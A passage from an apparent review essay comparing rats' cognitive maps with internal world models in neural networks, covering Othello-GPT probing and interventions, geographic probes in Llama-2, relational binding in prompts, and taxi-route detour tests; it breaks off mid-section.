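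Menezes and colleagues tried to reproduce these effects with simulated learners that used a successor representation stored in neural networks. The learners explored either an open ten-by-ten grid or a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze for 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. In the targeted condition, each trial without reward ended at the future goal. In another condition, the learner explored until time ran out and could start from several places. In a third, used only in the grid, trials ended at a wrong location.

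All three kinds of exploration led to faster learning than no exploration, and targeted exploration helped most. When the learners saw the grid as images, those that had explored towards the wrong location did worst of all in the first rewarded trials, much like Sutherland and Linggard's rats. The differences came from the learners' stored expectations. After targeted exploration, the table of expectations already resembled the one a rewarded learner eventually acquired, particularly near the goal.

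This gives a new answer to the old argument that removal from the end box was itself a reward. In the simulations, the learner received no reward for reaching the place where trials ended. But always ending at the same place taught it to expect to be there, which helped it find food there later.

The simulations don't establish that rats learn in this way. They match the experiments only in the order of the groups. In every condition except free exploration, Menezes and colleagues also had the learner repeatedly replay staying at the goal, to imitate a rat's time in the goal box. They admit that this is unusual and found learning was much worse without it, so the extra practice may account for some of the advantage of targeted exploration. They compared the learner with a program that replays individual remembered steps, whose later learning did not depend on the kind of exploration. But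 that program learns values from the replayed steps and doesn't search ahead from a junction, so it is a weak substitute for a rat with a map.

In 1933 C. T. Daub found that rats new to a maze did about as well as experienced rats if one-way doors, like those Blodgett used, stopped them from turning back. In the simulations, doors during exploration gave the successor learner a table that pointed forwards, and it could then master the maze without doors within a strict time limit. The program that replayed individual steps did not benefit from the doors.

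The table is a poor basis for finding completely new routes, because it contains only what the learner has come to expect from its own movements. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that it does not store where each action leads, which makes it hard to generate and compare several routes. When their learners used images, they could still head for the goal from a location they had never visited in training, because it looked similar to places they knew. Bennett had warned that animals might appear to take new shortcuts for much the same reason.

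We have little direct evidence about whether rats' brains form a map when the rats have nothing to gain from it. Menezes and colleagues point out that in most place cell experiments the animals run back and forth for rewards or chase scattered food. However, they describe a 2024 study of latent learning in mice by Guo and colleagues, in which many hippocampal cells remained weakly tuned to particular places but gradually became active together with other cells. Guo's group thinks that these cells, with sleep between visits, link separate place fields into a map.

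## How was a board found inside a model trained only on moves?

Neuroscientists can record only a fraction of the cells in a rat's hippocampus, but researchers can record every activation in a language model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this advantage to look for a board inside Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Othello-GPT became the best-known evidence that training on sequences can produce a world model, and much of the later work reuses it.

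### A game described only by its moves

Two players take turns putting black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

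Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The lists did not give the colours of the discs or show which ones turned over. The model also started with random weights, so nothing in it or its input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

The researchers used two collections of games. One had about 140,000 games between people who were presumably trying to win. The other had 20 million computer-generated games for training and another 3.8 million for testing, in which both sides chose at random among the legal moves. The model was a transformer with eight layers, activations of 512 numbers and about 25 million weights. To predict random play as well as possible, a model should give every legal move the same probability and illegal moves none, which requires distinguishing legal from illegal moves but no strategy.

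The model trained on the random games gave the highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. The figure was 5.17% for a model trained on the human games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the new model's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games. But different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the model could still have stored shorter patterns that recur after any opening.

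### Training a classifier for each square

To look for the board, Li and colleagues ran the trained model on many games and saved its activation after each move. They worked out the true board at that point by playing through the game. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activation alone. They fitted the probes on a random 80% of the positions and tested them on the rest, so a test position could come from a game that had also supplied training positions. They repeated this for each of the eight layers and for an untrained network.

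The researchers tried both linear and nonlinear probes. A nonlinear probe computes many weighted sums, sets any negative ones to zero, and combines the results with further weights. It can therefore detect combinations that a single weighted sum would miss. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
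| Trained on human games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. One that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours would be wrong about half as often, or 23.5% of the time. The linear probes did little better than that. They identified which squares the players had used, which anyone can read off the list of moves. The best nonlinear probes misclassified only about one square per board.

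### Did the probe find the board or compute it?

In Othello, as in noughts and crosses, the moves determine the board, and even an untrained network preserves much of the information about the moves. A powerful enough probe might therefore have computed the board from that information instead of finding it in the network.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your current game of Othello. You would conclude that whatever had been calling out legal moves was keeping track of the board. But the analogy makes the inference look too easy, because the seeds are visible to anyone. A researcher has to train a probe before any board appears, and the probe's training might have created the board.

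Li and colleagues' main safeguard was a comparison with an untrained network. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from a scrambled copy of the moves, it should have done well on that network too, but it was wrong about 26% of the time. Training had clearly changed the activations in a way that helped the probe. However, it might only have arranged the moves so that the probe could compute the board from them more easily.

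In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a different check. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, encodes parts of speech. For their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as a verb throughout. The language model can't have learned these tags from English, so a probe should be able to predict them only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

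selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with one intermediate step scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the nonlinear probe predicted random tags almost as well as grammatical ones, its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

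Control tasks can also correct a misleading comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, so the layer seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

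*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as a standard check, but this check has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested another way of extracting parts of speech, which got 74.48% of the random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone.

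Li and colleagues did not use a control task. The concern with Othello is that the probe itself might compute which discs turn over, and an ordinary control task would not have settled this because it measures how much a probe can memorise.

### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board that their probe had found. They picked a position and a square, such as a white disc on E6, and changed the activation until the probe classified the disc as black. Each small change followed the rule

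x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the direction in which L grows fastest, so subtracting it brings the probe's output closer to that board. The intervention changes the activation while keeping the probe's coefficients fixed, which is the reverse of training a probe.

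Changing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still fit the original board. In one example the disc had returned to its original colour by the next layer. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activation again at every later layer. The method worked best when they started at the fourth layer. If they started much later, the model had too few layers left to compute new moves.

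To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the model's most probable moves. Suppose there are five legal moves and the model's top five include four of them. It has missed one legal move and included an illegal one, which counts as two errors. Without any intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12.

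The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the model could not have memorized the moves that go with them. Its later layers must combine the states of individual squares in roughly the way the rules require.

The intervention also helps with the worry that the probe computed the board from information the model didn't use in its predictions. If it had, changing that information so that the probe decoded a different board should not have produced the right new moves. The test is much more exact than stimulating place cells in mice, because each altered disc in Othello implies a particular list of legal moves, while Robinson and colleagues could check only whether the mice licked early or ran too far.

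Li and colleagues also flipped each disc in turn to see which squares affected a given prediction. In the model trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. The predictions of the model trained on human games depended on many other squares too, as we would expect if it had learned something about good play.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model with different labels. The probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. They were up to 99.6% accurate on 1,000 held-out games. Linear probes for black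 and white never did better than 75%.

A linear probe can't work out whether a disc is black or white from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe can only compute a total of the form am + bt + c and compare it with a cut-off. The totals for the two black cases are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. The totals for the two white cases also average c, so no cut-off can separate the black cases from the white ones. A nonlinear probe can compute whether m and t are equal. The earlier probes had therefore done some computing of their own, but perhaps only this last step.

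The model's encoding suits the game, since the rules are the same for both players and a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. It also makes interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors. Adding a fixed vector is a much cruder operation than Li and colleagues' repeated adjustments, so it is harder to argue that the board information came from the probe rather than the model.

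Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no board. A failed probe is evidence only against the categories the researcher chose. Even the distinction between linear and nonlinear codes can depend on those categories. If a model that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance, we could call the neuron a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance.

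Their own comparison with an untrained network is less helpful. Probes on that network were only 34% to 37% accurate, although always answering "empty" would score about 53%, and the paper doesn't explain why they did so badly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a better baseline. It measures how well one can predict the state of a square from summaries of the moves, made without working out which discs turn over. The fullest summary includes who played on the square and how long ago, and some information about the most recent moves. Any accuracy beyond this baseline has to come from tracking the discs that changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* applies the test to the original model and concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are relative to the player about to move.

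The same paper looked at positions after a pass. In Othello, a player with no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't record passes, so the model has to infer them. Its top prediction was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. A model that assumed the players always alternated would probably do much worse after a pass.

### A board the model doesn't always use

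Some of the board is easy to find in the model. Nanda and colleagues showed that attention in the first layer copies forward which squares the players have used. A linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% after it. Later activations also mark which discs the latest move flipped. With the mark for one disc removed, the model's predictions averaged 0.49 errors when scored against a board where that disc had not been flipped, compared with 1.69 without the intervention.

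But the model doesn't always work out the board before it chooses a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and more of them are likely to be legal moves, so a simpler method may be good enough. Yet changing the model's internal board late in the game also changed its predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. The model seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, much as Packard and McGaugh's rats had learned both a place and a turn.

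In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found a clearer case of a model that encodes the board without using it. They trained models with one to eight layers. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered much of the board from one-layer models. But when they changed the board encoded in a one-layer model, its predictions did not change as they should have.

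In a different test, researchers took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and changed the model's activations to represent the board after the other. If the model used the board, its predictions should then resemble those it would have made after the other move. In an eight-layer model, changing the activations worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It failed in the last two layers, where the probes were about 99.5% accurate.

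After the last layer, only the conversion into probabilities remains, so the model has no layer left in which to work out legal moves from an altered board. A shallow model may never reach the stage where it could use an altered board.

### One rule or many small ones?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the model works out its board by combining many separate rules, each of which covers a few particular squares and may be wrong on its own. A programmer would instead write one rule for turning over discs and apply it to every square in every direction.

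Lin and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single unit in one of the model's layers, that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the model towards classifying the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Sometimes this is wrong, and later layers have to correct it. They also saw the model's classification of a square change back and forth across the first five layers, which we would expect if the model were adding up many imperfect rules.

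They found similar rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make a move legal. For about 75% of these, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 responded to the arrangement almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because some squares, such as the corners, can't be legal in the first few moves.

Finding such neurons does not show how much the model depends on them. When Lin and colleagues switched off the ones in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the relevant move fell by only 1.5% on average. They acknowledge that the model might have learned a single compact method as well as the local rules.

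In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for local rules more systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to a particular arrangement of discs.

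Outside the centre of the board, this reduced a move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that arrangement made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different arrangement did. The trees had therefore identified the right neurons. But in the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability about two-thirds of the time, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Singh and colleagues mention work by Maar that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from move to move. These circuits don't fit the description of local rules.

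Some readers of Lin and colleagues' post doubted that local rules are an alternative to an algorithm. One pointed out that a short program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If the computer made all the checks at once, an observer might see only operations that seemed unrelated. On this view, we should ask whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

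Another reply was that many rough rules running in parallel may be close to the best that Othello-GPT's transformer architecture allows. A person can update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it finishes computing the board for one move too late to use it in computing the next, so it has to work with partial results.

The model could use local rules and still represent the board, because the rules could be how it computes the board. It would then still have a world model by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later adopted, which requires only that a model represent the present state. But the local-rules account should make us less confident that the model has learned Othello in general, because a collection of rules for particular squares could work almost perfectly on ordinary games and fail in unusual positions.

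### Re-examining Othello and turning to chess

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of both the board and the rules, but the evidence for the board is much better. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules by training linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. The activations therefore contain information about which rule a move breaks. That information could come from many local checks, so the result doesn't show that the model has a general version of each rule.

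In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to do without probes, which they thought might pick up accidental correlations and could not reveal how a model arranges the whole board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. A model that keeps an accurate board should predict the second move about as accurately as the first, so this gap deserves more attention than it gets in the paper.

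Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear transformation that would align one model's activations with another's. The similarity was often above 80%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker, because two models could resemble each other by representing the list of moves in similar ways, without either having a board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that few random games, the same kinds of model predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so a high similarity between them hardly shows that they share an accurate board.

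Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and found that the models seemed to track the pieces, which gave Li and colleagues the idea for their Othello experiment. In 2024 Karvonen looked inside a chess model for representations of the board and the players' skill. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes this history and introduces a test based on ten million games, in which researchers train models directly to track the board. The test is useful for comparing network designs, but it can't show whether a representation of the board forms when a model learns only to predict moves.

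Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the dedicated chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves internally and relies on these representations in some positions. This does not show whether a model can reconstruct the board from moves alone, because Leela receives the board as its input.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a harder test of models trained on chess moves. In ordinary tests, even the models trained on the smaller collections of games predicted legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time. The researchers then took 1,000 ten-move openings from each model's training games and had adversarial programs continue them in ways meant to make the model break the rules. Against most of the models, at least one program succeeded nearly every time. The paper concludes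 that the models' implicit world models "are not sound". Othello is simpler than chess, and Othello-GPT makes far fewer mistakes on random games, but we can't tell from its average error rate how it would do against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

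## Do large language models hold maps of places and relationships?

Othello-GPT trained only on lists of moves, but each list determined an exact board. Large language models train on ordinary text, which describes the world incompletely and sometimes wrongly. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map by trying to read the latitude and longitude of places from these models' activations.

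Gurnee and Tegmark used Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their main list contained 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world. They ran each name through the model, saved the activation at its last token, and fitted linear probes to predict the place's coordinates from it. They used the same method to predict the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, and repeated it on several smaller lists, including one of places in New York City.

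They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On places not used for fitting, the probes scored 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For years of death, the scores were 0.79 and 0.84, but for places in New York City the score was only 0.36 even for the largest model. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking the model for a place's coordinates also made little difference, so the name alone was enough to activate whatever the probes detected.

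### Country labels or coordinates?

A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the model has just two location features, one for being in France and one for being in Japan. The probe can give the French feature a coefficient of 46 and the Japanese one a coefficient of 36, roughly the latitudes of the two countries' centres. It will then put both Paris and Marseille at 46 degrees north, which is close enough for a good score on a world map. But the layout of the countries would come from the coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe.

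Gurnee and Tegmark saw this problem and refitted the probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give an error of 50%. For the largest model, the error was 7% when the probe was trained on other places in the country and 16% when it was not. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence for real coordinates, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. Probes trained on one type of place, such as cities, also mostly worked on other types, such as natural landmarks.

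Some individual neurons in the models responded to location or date without being trained to. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model predicted when a famous song, film or book was written. This could change the decade to which the model gave the highest probability.

Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off neurons that responded to location and looked for the words in Wikipedia articles that the model then predicted much worse. For one neuron, these were mostly details of climate, such as the code for a type of tropical savanna. For another, the words included "Europe" in phrases about the highest mountain or oldest city in Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons, but such predictions require only rough information about the region. A stronger test would be to move a city's encoded position and check whether the model's answers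 about distances, directions and neighbouring cities all changed to match, much as flipping one disc in Othello-GPT's encoded board changed which moves it predicted as legal. Gurnee and Tegmark did not try this, and they called it a conjecture that the model uses these representations in a larger world model.

### Geography in the newspapers

Text contains a good deal of geographical information, which even a method with no built-in representation of space can extract. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, to samples from three American newspapers. They compared the vectors of 50 large American cities and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

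The cities' positions on the two axes correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.61 depending on the newspaper and the axis. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet did better, with correlations of about 0.8. The method recovers only how near the cities are to one another, so it could just as well produce a map with north and south reversed. Similar methods have reconstructed maps from novels, according to *Reconstructing Maps from Text*.

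Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but thought the correlations fairly weak and the samples of cities too small. They did not test word vectors on their own list of places, but Barenholtz (2026) did in *World Properties without World Models*. He used static vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and fitted the same kind of probe. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on which published set of vectors he used.

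The words with the most similar vectors suggest what information the probe was using. The names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west had vectors closer to those of American universities and cities. Together, these words indicate roughly which part of the world a text is about, although none of them gives a coordinate.

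An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns called Paris, so Barenholtz also tried a set with one vector for each Wikipedia article. He compared these with activations from Llama-2 and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on much less text. The table gives results for 5,984 places he held back from fitting.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Correlation for latitude within countries | Median error |
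|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| One vector for each Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

The article vectors matched Pythia's R² on coordinates and roughly matched Llama-2's on years of death. Llama-2's R² on coordinates is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only which country each place was in could get about 0.96 by guessing the average position of places in that country.

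Barenholtz then left out whole continents instead of single countries. Every probe's predictions for the missing continent were worse than using that continent's average position for every place. A probe fitted without France can still place it by the features it shares with Belgium and Spain, which may be why the earlier test with missing countries went better. If the model had one direction for latitude and another for longitude, we would expect a probe fitted to the rest of the world to do reasonably well on a new continent. But a probe with thousands of coefficients may rely on regional features even when a more general direction is available, so its failure doesn't prove that the model lacks such directions.

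### What the word vectors miss

Llama-2's median error was less than a third of the article vectors', a difference that is much harder to see in R². The article vectors did worse despite two advantages. Someone had already matched each of them to the right place, whereas Llama-2 had to infer the place from its name, and they came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the list of places.

Llama-2 also encodes more about positions within countries than the table suggests. When Barenholtz removed everything from its activations that a linear rule could predict from the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less. But about 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, so even perfect information about where places lie within their countries would have scored only about 0.04. A new probe fitted to what was left ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53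 for longitude. These fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the word vectors could predict. The activations therefore contain some information about the layout of individual countries that is not in the word vectors.

A language model trained only on text can learn geography only from text, so finding geography in word associations cannot show that the model has no map. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that a geographical map can form without spatial computation or a memory system dedicated to space. If so, a model could build a real map from word associations.

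Barenholtz shows that decoding coordinates from a language model is poor evidence that it has a map, because we can also decode rough coordinates from a fixed table of word vectors, which does no navigation. He does not claim that language models lack maps. His comparison does not cover the experiments on single neurons, and findings from a 2023 model may not show what newer models encode.

### Alice, Beth and Eve

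Models learn many associations with real places during training. Qin and colleagues largely avoided these associations by describing new relationships in the prompt. They tested 11 models with publicly available weights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from about 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The prompts covered 14 kinds of relationship, including family trees, comparisons of height, compass directions, and genes that activate or repress one another.

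Each prompt linked three people or things in two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then had to answer a question such as who Carol's grandmother is, without extra training or worked examples. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. A model may know from training what a grandmother is, but it could only get the relationship between two meaningless strings from the prompt.

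Qin and colleagues considered two ways a model might store the first statement. It might attach the tag "has mother Alice" to Beth, which they call attribute tagging. Or it might combine Beth's name with a separate, name-free record of her role in the family, which they call identity–structure binding.

To distinguish these possibilities, they gave the model a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" in the original prompt, at every layer, with those from the first "Eve". If the model uses tags, the activations should carry the tag "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If it stores roles separately from names, Eve should take over Beth's role, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

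The model answered Alice, and the probability of Daisy hardly rose. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the second statement in the original prompt still named Beth as Carol's mother. When asked for Alice's daughter, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with new names and found similar patterns for every kind of relationship and every model that could do the task in the first place.

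The answer about Carol is the most informative. If the model had only stored the words in order, the change would have given it "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", from which it could not have worked out who Eve's daughter was. The activation at "Eve" must have carried something that connected her to the rest of the family. But both prompts introduced their characters in the same order, so her role could be just "second person mentioned", with the words "has daughter" linking the second person to the third. Qin and colleagues ruled out codes for exact positions in the prompt, but their tests would not have ruled out a label like this.

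In most cases, the model seems to combine name and role by adding two vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Daisy's activation is (3, 1) when she is a grandmother and (3, 5) when she is a granddaughter. The difference, (0, 4), should be the same for anyone who changes from grandmother to granddaughter. Adding it to Alice's activation as a grandmother, say (7, 1), gives (7, 5), which should represent her as a granddaughter. Qin and colleagues added such a difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Carol's, and the model mostly answered as if the two had exchanged roles. Some comparisons of rank and order were exceptions.

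### Separate links or a common scale?

A model could store the relationships as separate links, with Alice linked to Beth and Beth to Carol, and combine them only when a question requires it. Or it could give each person a position on a common scale as it reads, which is much like path integration in animals. If Alice is at 0 and each daughter is one generation further down, Beth is at 1 and Carol at 2. The model could then compare Alice's position with Carol's without going through Beth.

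To find out which the models did, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt that differed only in the first relationship: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Beth is at −1 and Carol is back at 0, which makes her Alice's sister. They copied the activations from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" into the original prompt. If those activations contain Carol's position on a common scale, the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If they contain only her link to Beth, which is the same in both prompts, the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

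The models generally still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, and they also tended to follow the links for the other kinds of relationship. The exceptions were mostly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues copied activations in the opposite direction, from the granddaughter prompt into the sister prompt, one model's answers to some questions followed the prompt that the activations came from. With the same altered activations, its answer to another question followed the links. The change also disrupted its answer about Beth and Carol, whose relationship was the same in both prompts. That disruption is hard to explain if the copied activations held only links, but we would expect it if Carol's position no longer fitted Beth's. The models therefore seem to store some information about overall position as well, and Qin and colleagues don't know why the models use it for some questions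 and not others.

Even a single link may not be one record that works in both directions. Attention uses "keys" to find information at earlier words and "values" to pass that information on. Qin and colleagues found a set of keys and values, about 1% of the total, that was enough for the model to connect names with roles. When they replaced some of Alice's values with Daisy's, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, which contradicts the first answer. With yes-or-no questions, however, a similar change to the keys altered the answers in both directions.

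### Does a set of links count as a map?

Qin and colleagues call this organisation analogous to a cognitive map. That is reasonable by Tolman's standards, since the links do not specify any particular response. A model can use the same links to name Carol's grandmother or Alice's granddaughter. The one-way false memory would be strange in a map drawn on paper, but Tolman did not require rats' cognitive maps to be consistent.

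In one respect, the models' map is more like a comprehensive map than a strip map. The prompts describe a single chain of three people, which looks like a strip, but a strip map leads to only one goal. The models could start from either end of the chain and answer questions about anyone in it, much as a rat with a comprehensive map can still use it from a new starting point.

Separate links could also form a comprehensive map if there were enough of them and the model could search them for a route around a blocked path. But to choose path 6 in the sunburst maze, a rat would have needed distances and directions as well as links. A family tree has no straight-line shortcuts, so a model loses little by storing it as links. Exact age differences would fit naturally on a common scale, yet the models seem to have relied mainly on links for these too.

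The models' searches were not always reliable. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, it is impossible to tell whether Alice is taller than Carol. The models had instructions to answer "Unknown" in such cases, but they often didn't. The experiments also could not test whether a model would find another route if one link were missing, because a chain of three has only one route between any two of its members.

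## Do models with a decodable map cope with detours and new tasks?

A city, unlike a chain of three people, offers alternative routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and then forced the taxi to take detours. Their study is the closest counterpart in language-model research to Tolman's blocked mazes.

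### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north-west or east. The models never received the map and had to predict each next direction from the list so far.

The three sets of routes contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, and 91 million random walks. The researchers computed the noisy paths after randomly changing the street lengths, which has an effect similar to traffic.

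All three models did very well on ordinary tests. Given a new origin-destination pair, they produced a legal route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

For the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The model only had to continue from a corner it would not have chosen. All the streets stayed open, so unlike a rat that finds a passage blocked, the model did not have to revise its map.

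Even so, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the shortest-path model's legal routes from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would have included a detour. The model therefore seems to have failed after almost any detour. By contrast, 97% of the random-walk model's routes were still legal with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn.

### Merging and separating histories

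Vafa and colleagues also designed two tests of whether a model tracks places consistently. Suppose a street has four corners, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and a taxi starts at corner 2. The histories "east" and "east, west, east" both take it to corner 3, so the same continuations are legal after each. A model that permits "west, west" after only one of them fails to treat the two histories as leading to the same corner.

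The history "east" leads to corner 3, and "east, west" leads to corner 2. The taxi can go east or west from either corner, so the next turn alone can't distinguish them. But "east, east" is legal only from corner 2, and "west, west" only from corner 3. A model that permits "east, east" after both histories has failed to separate them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some continuation is legal from only one of them.

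A model can fail both tests and still predict the next turn almost perfectly. On a street with 1,000 corners, a model with no information about where any taxi is could always predict that the taxi will keep going the same way. Its prediction would be legal at 998 of the corners. But it would predict different continuations for two taxis that reach corner 500 from opposite sides, although the same ones are legal for both. It would also predict the same endless run east for two taxis heading east from corners 400 and 600, although the second will reach the end of the street 200 moves sooner.

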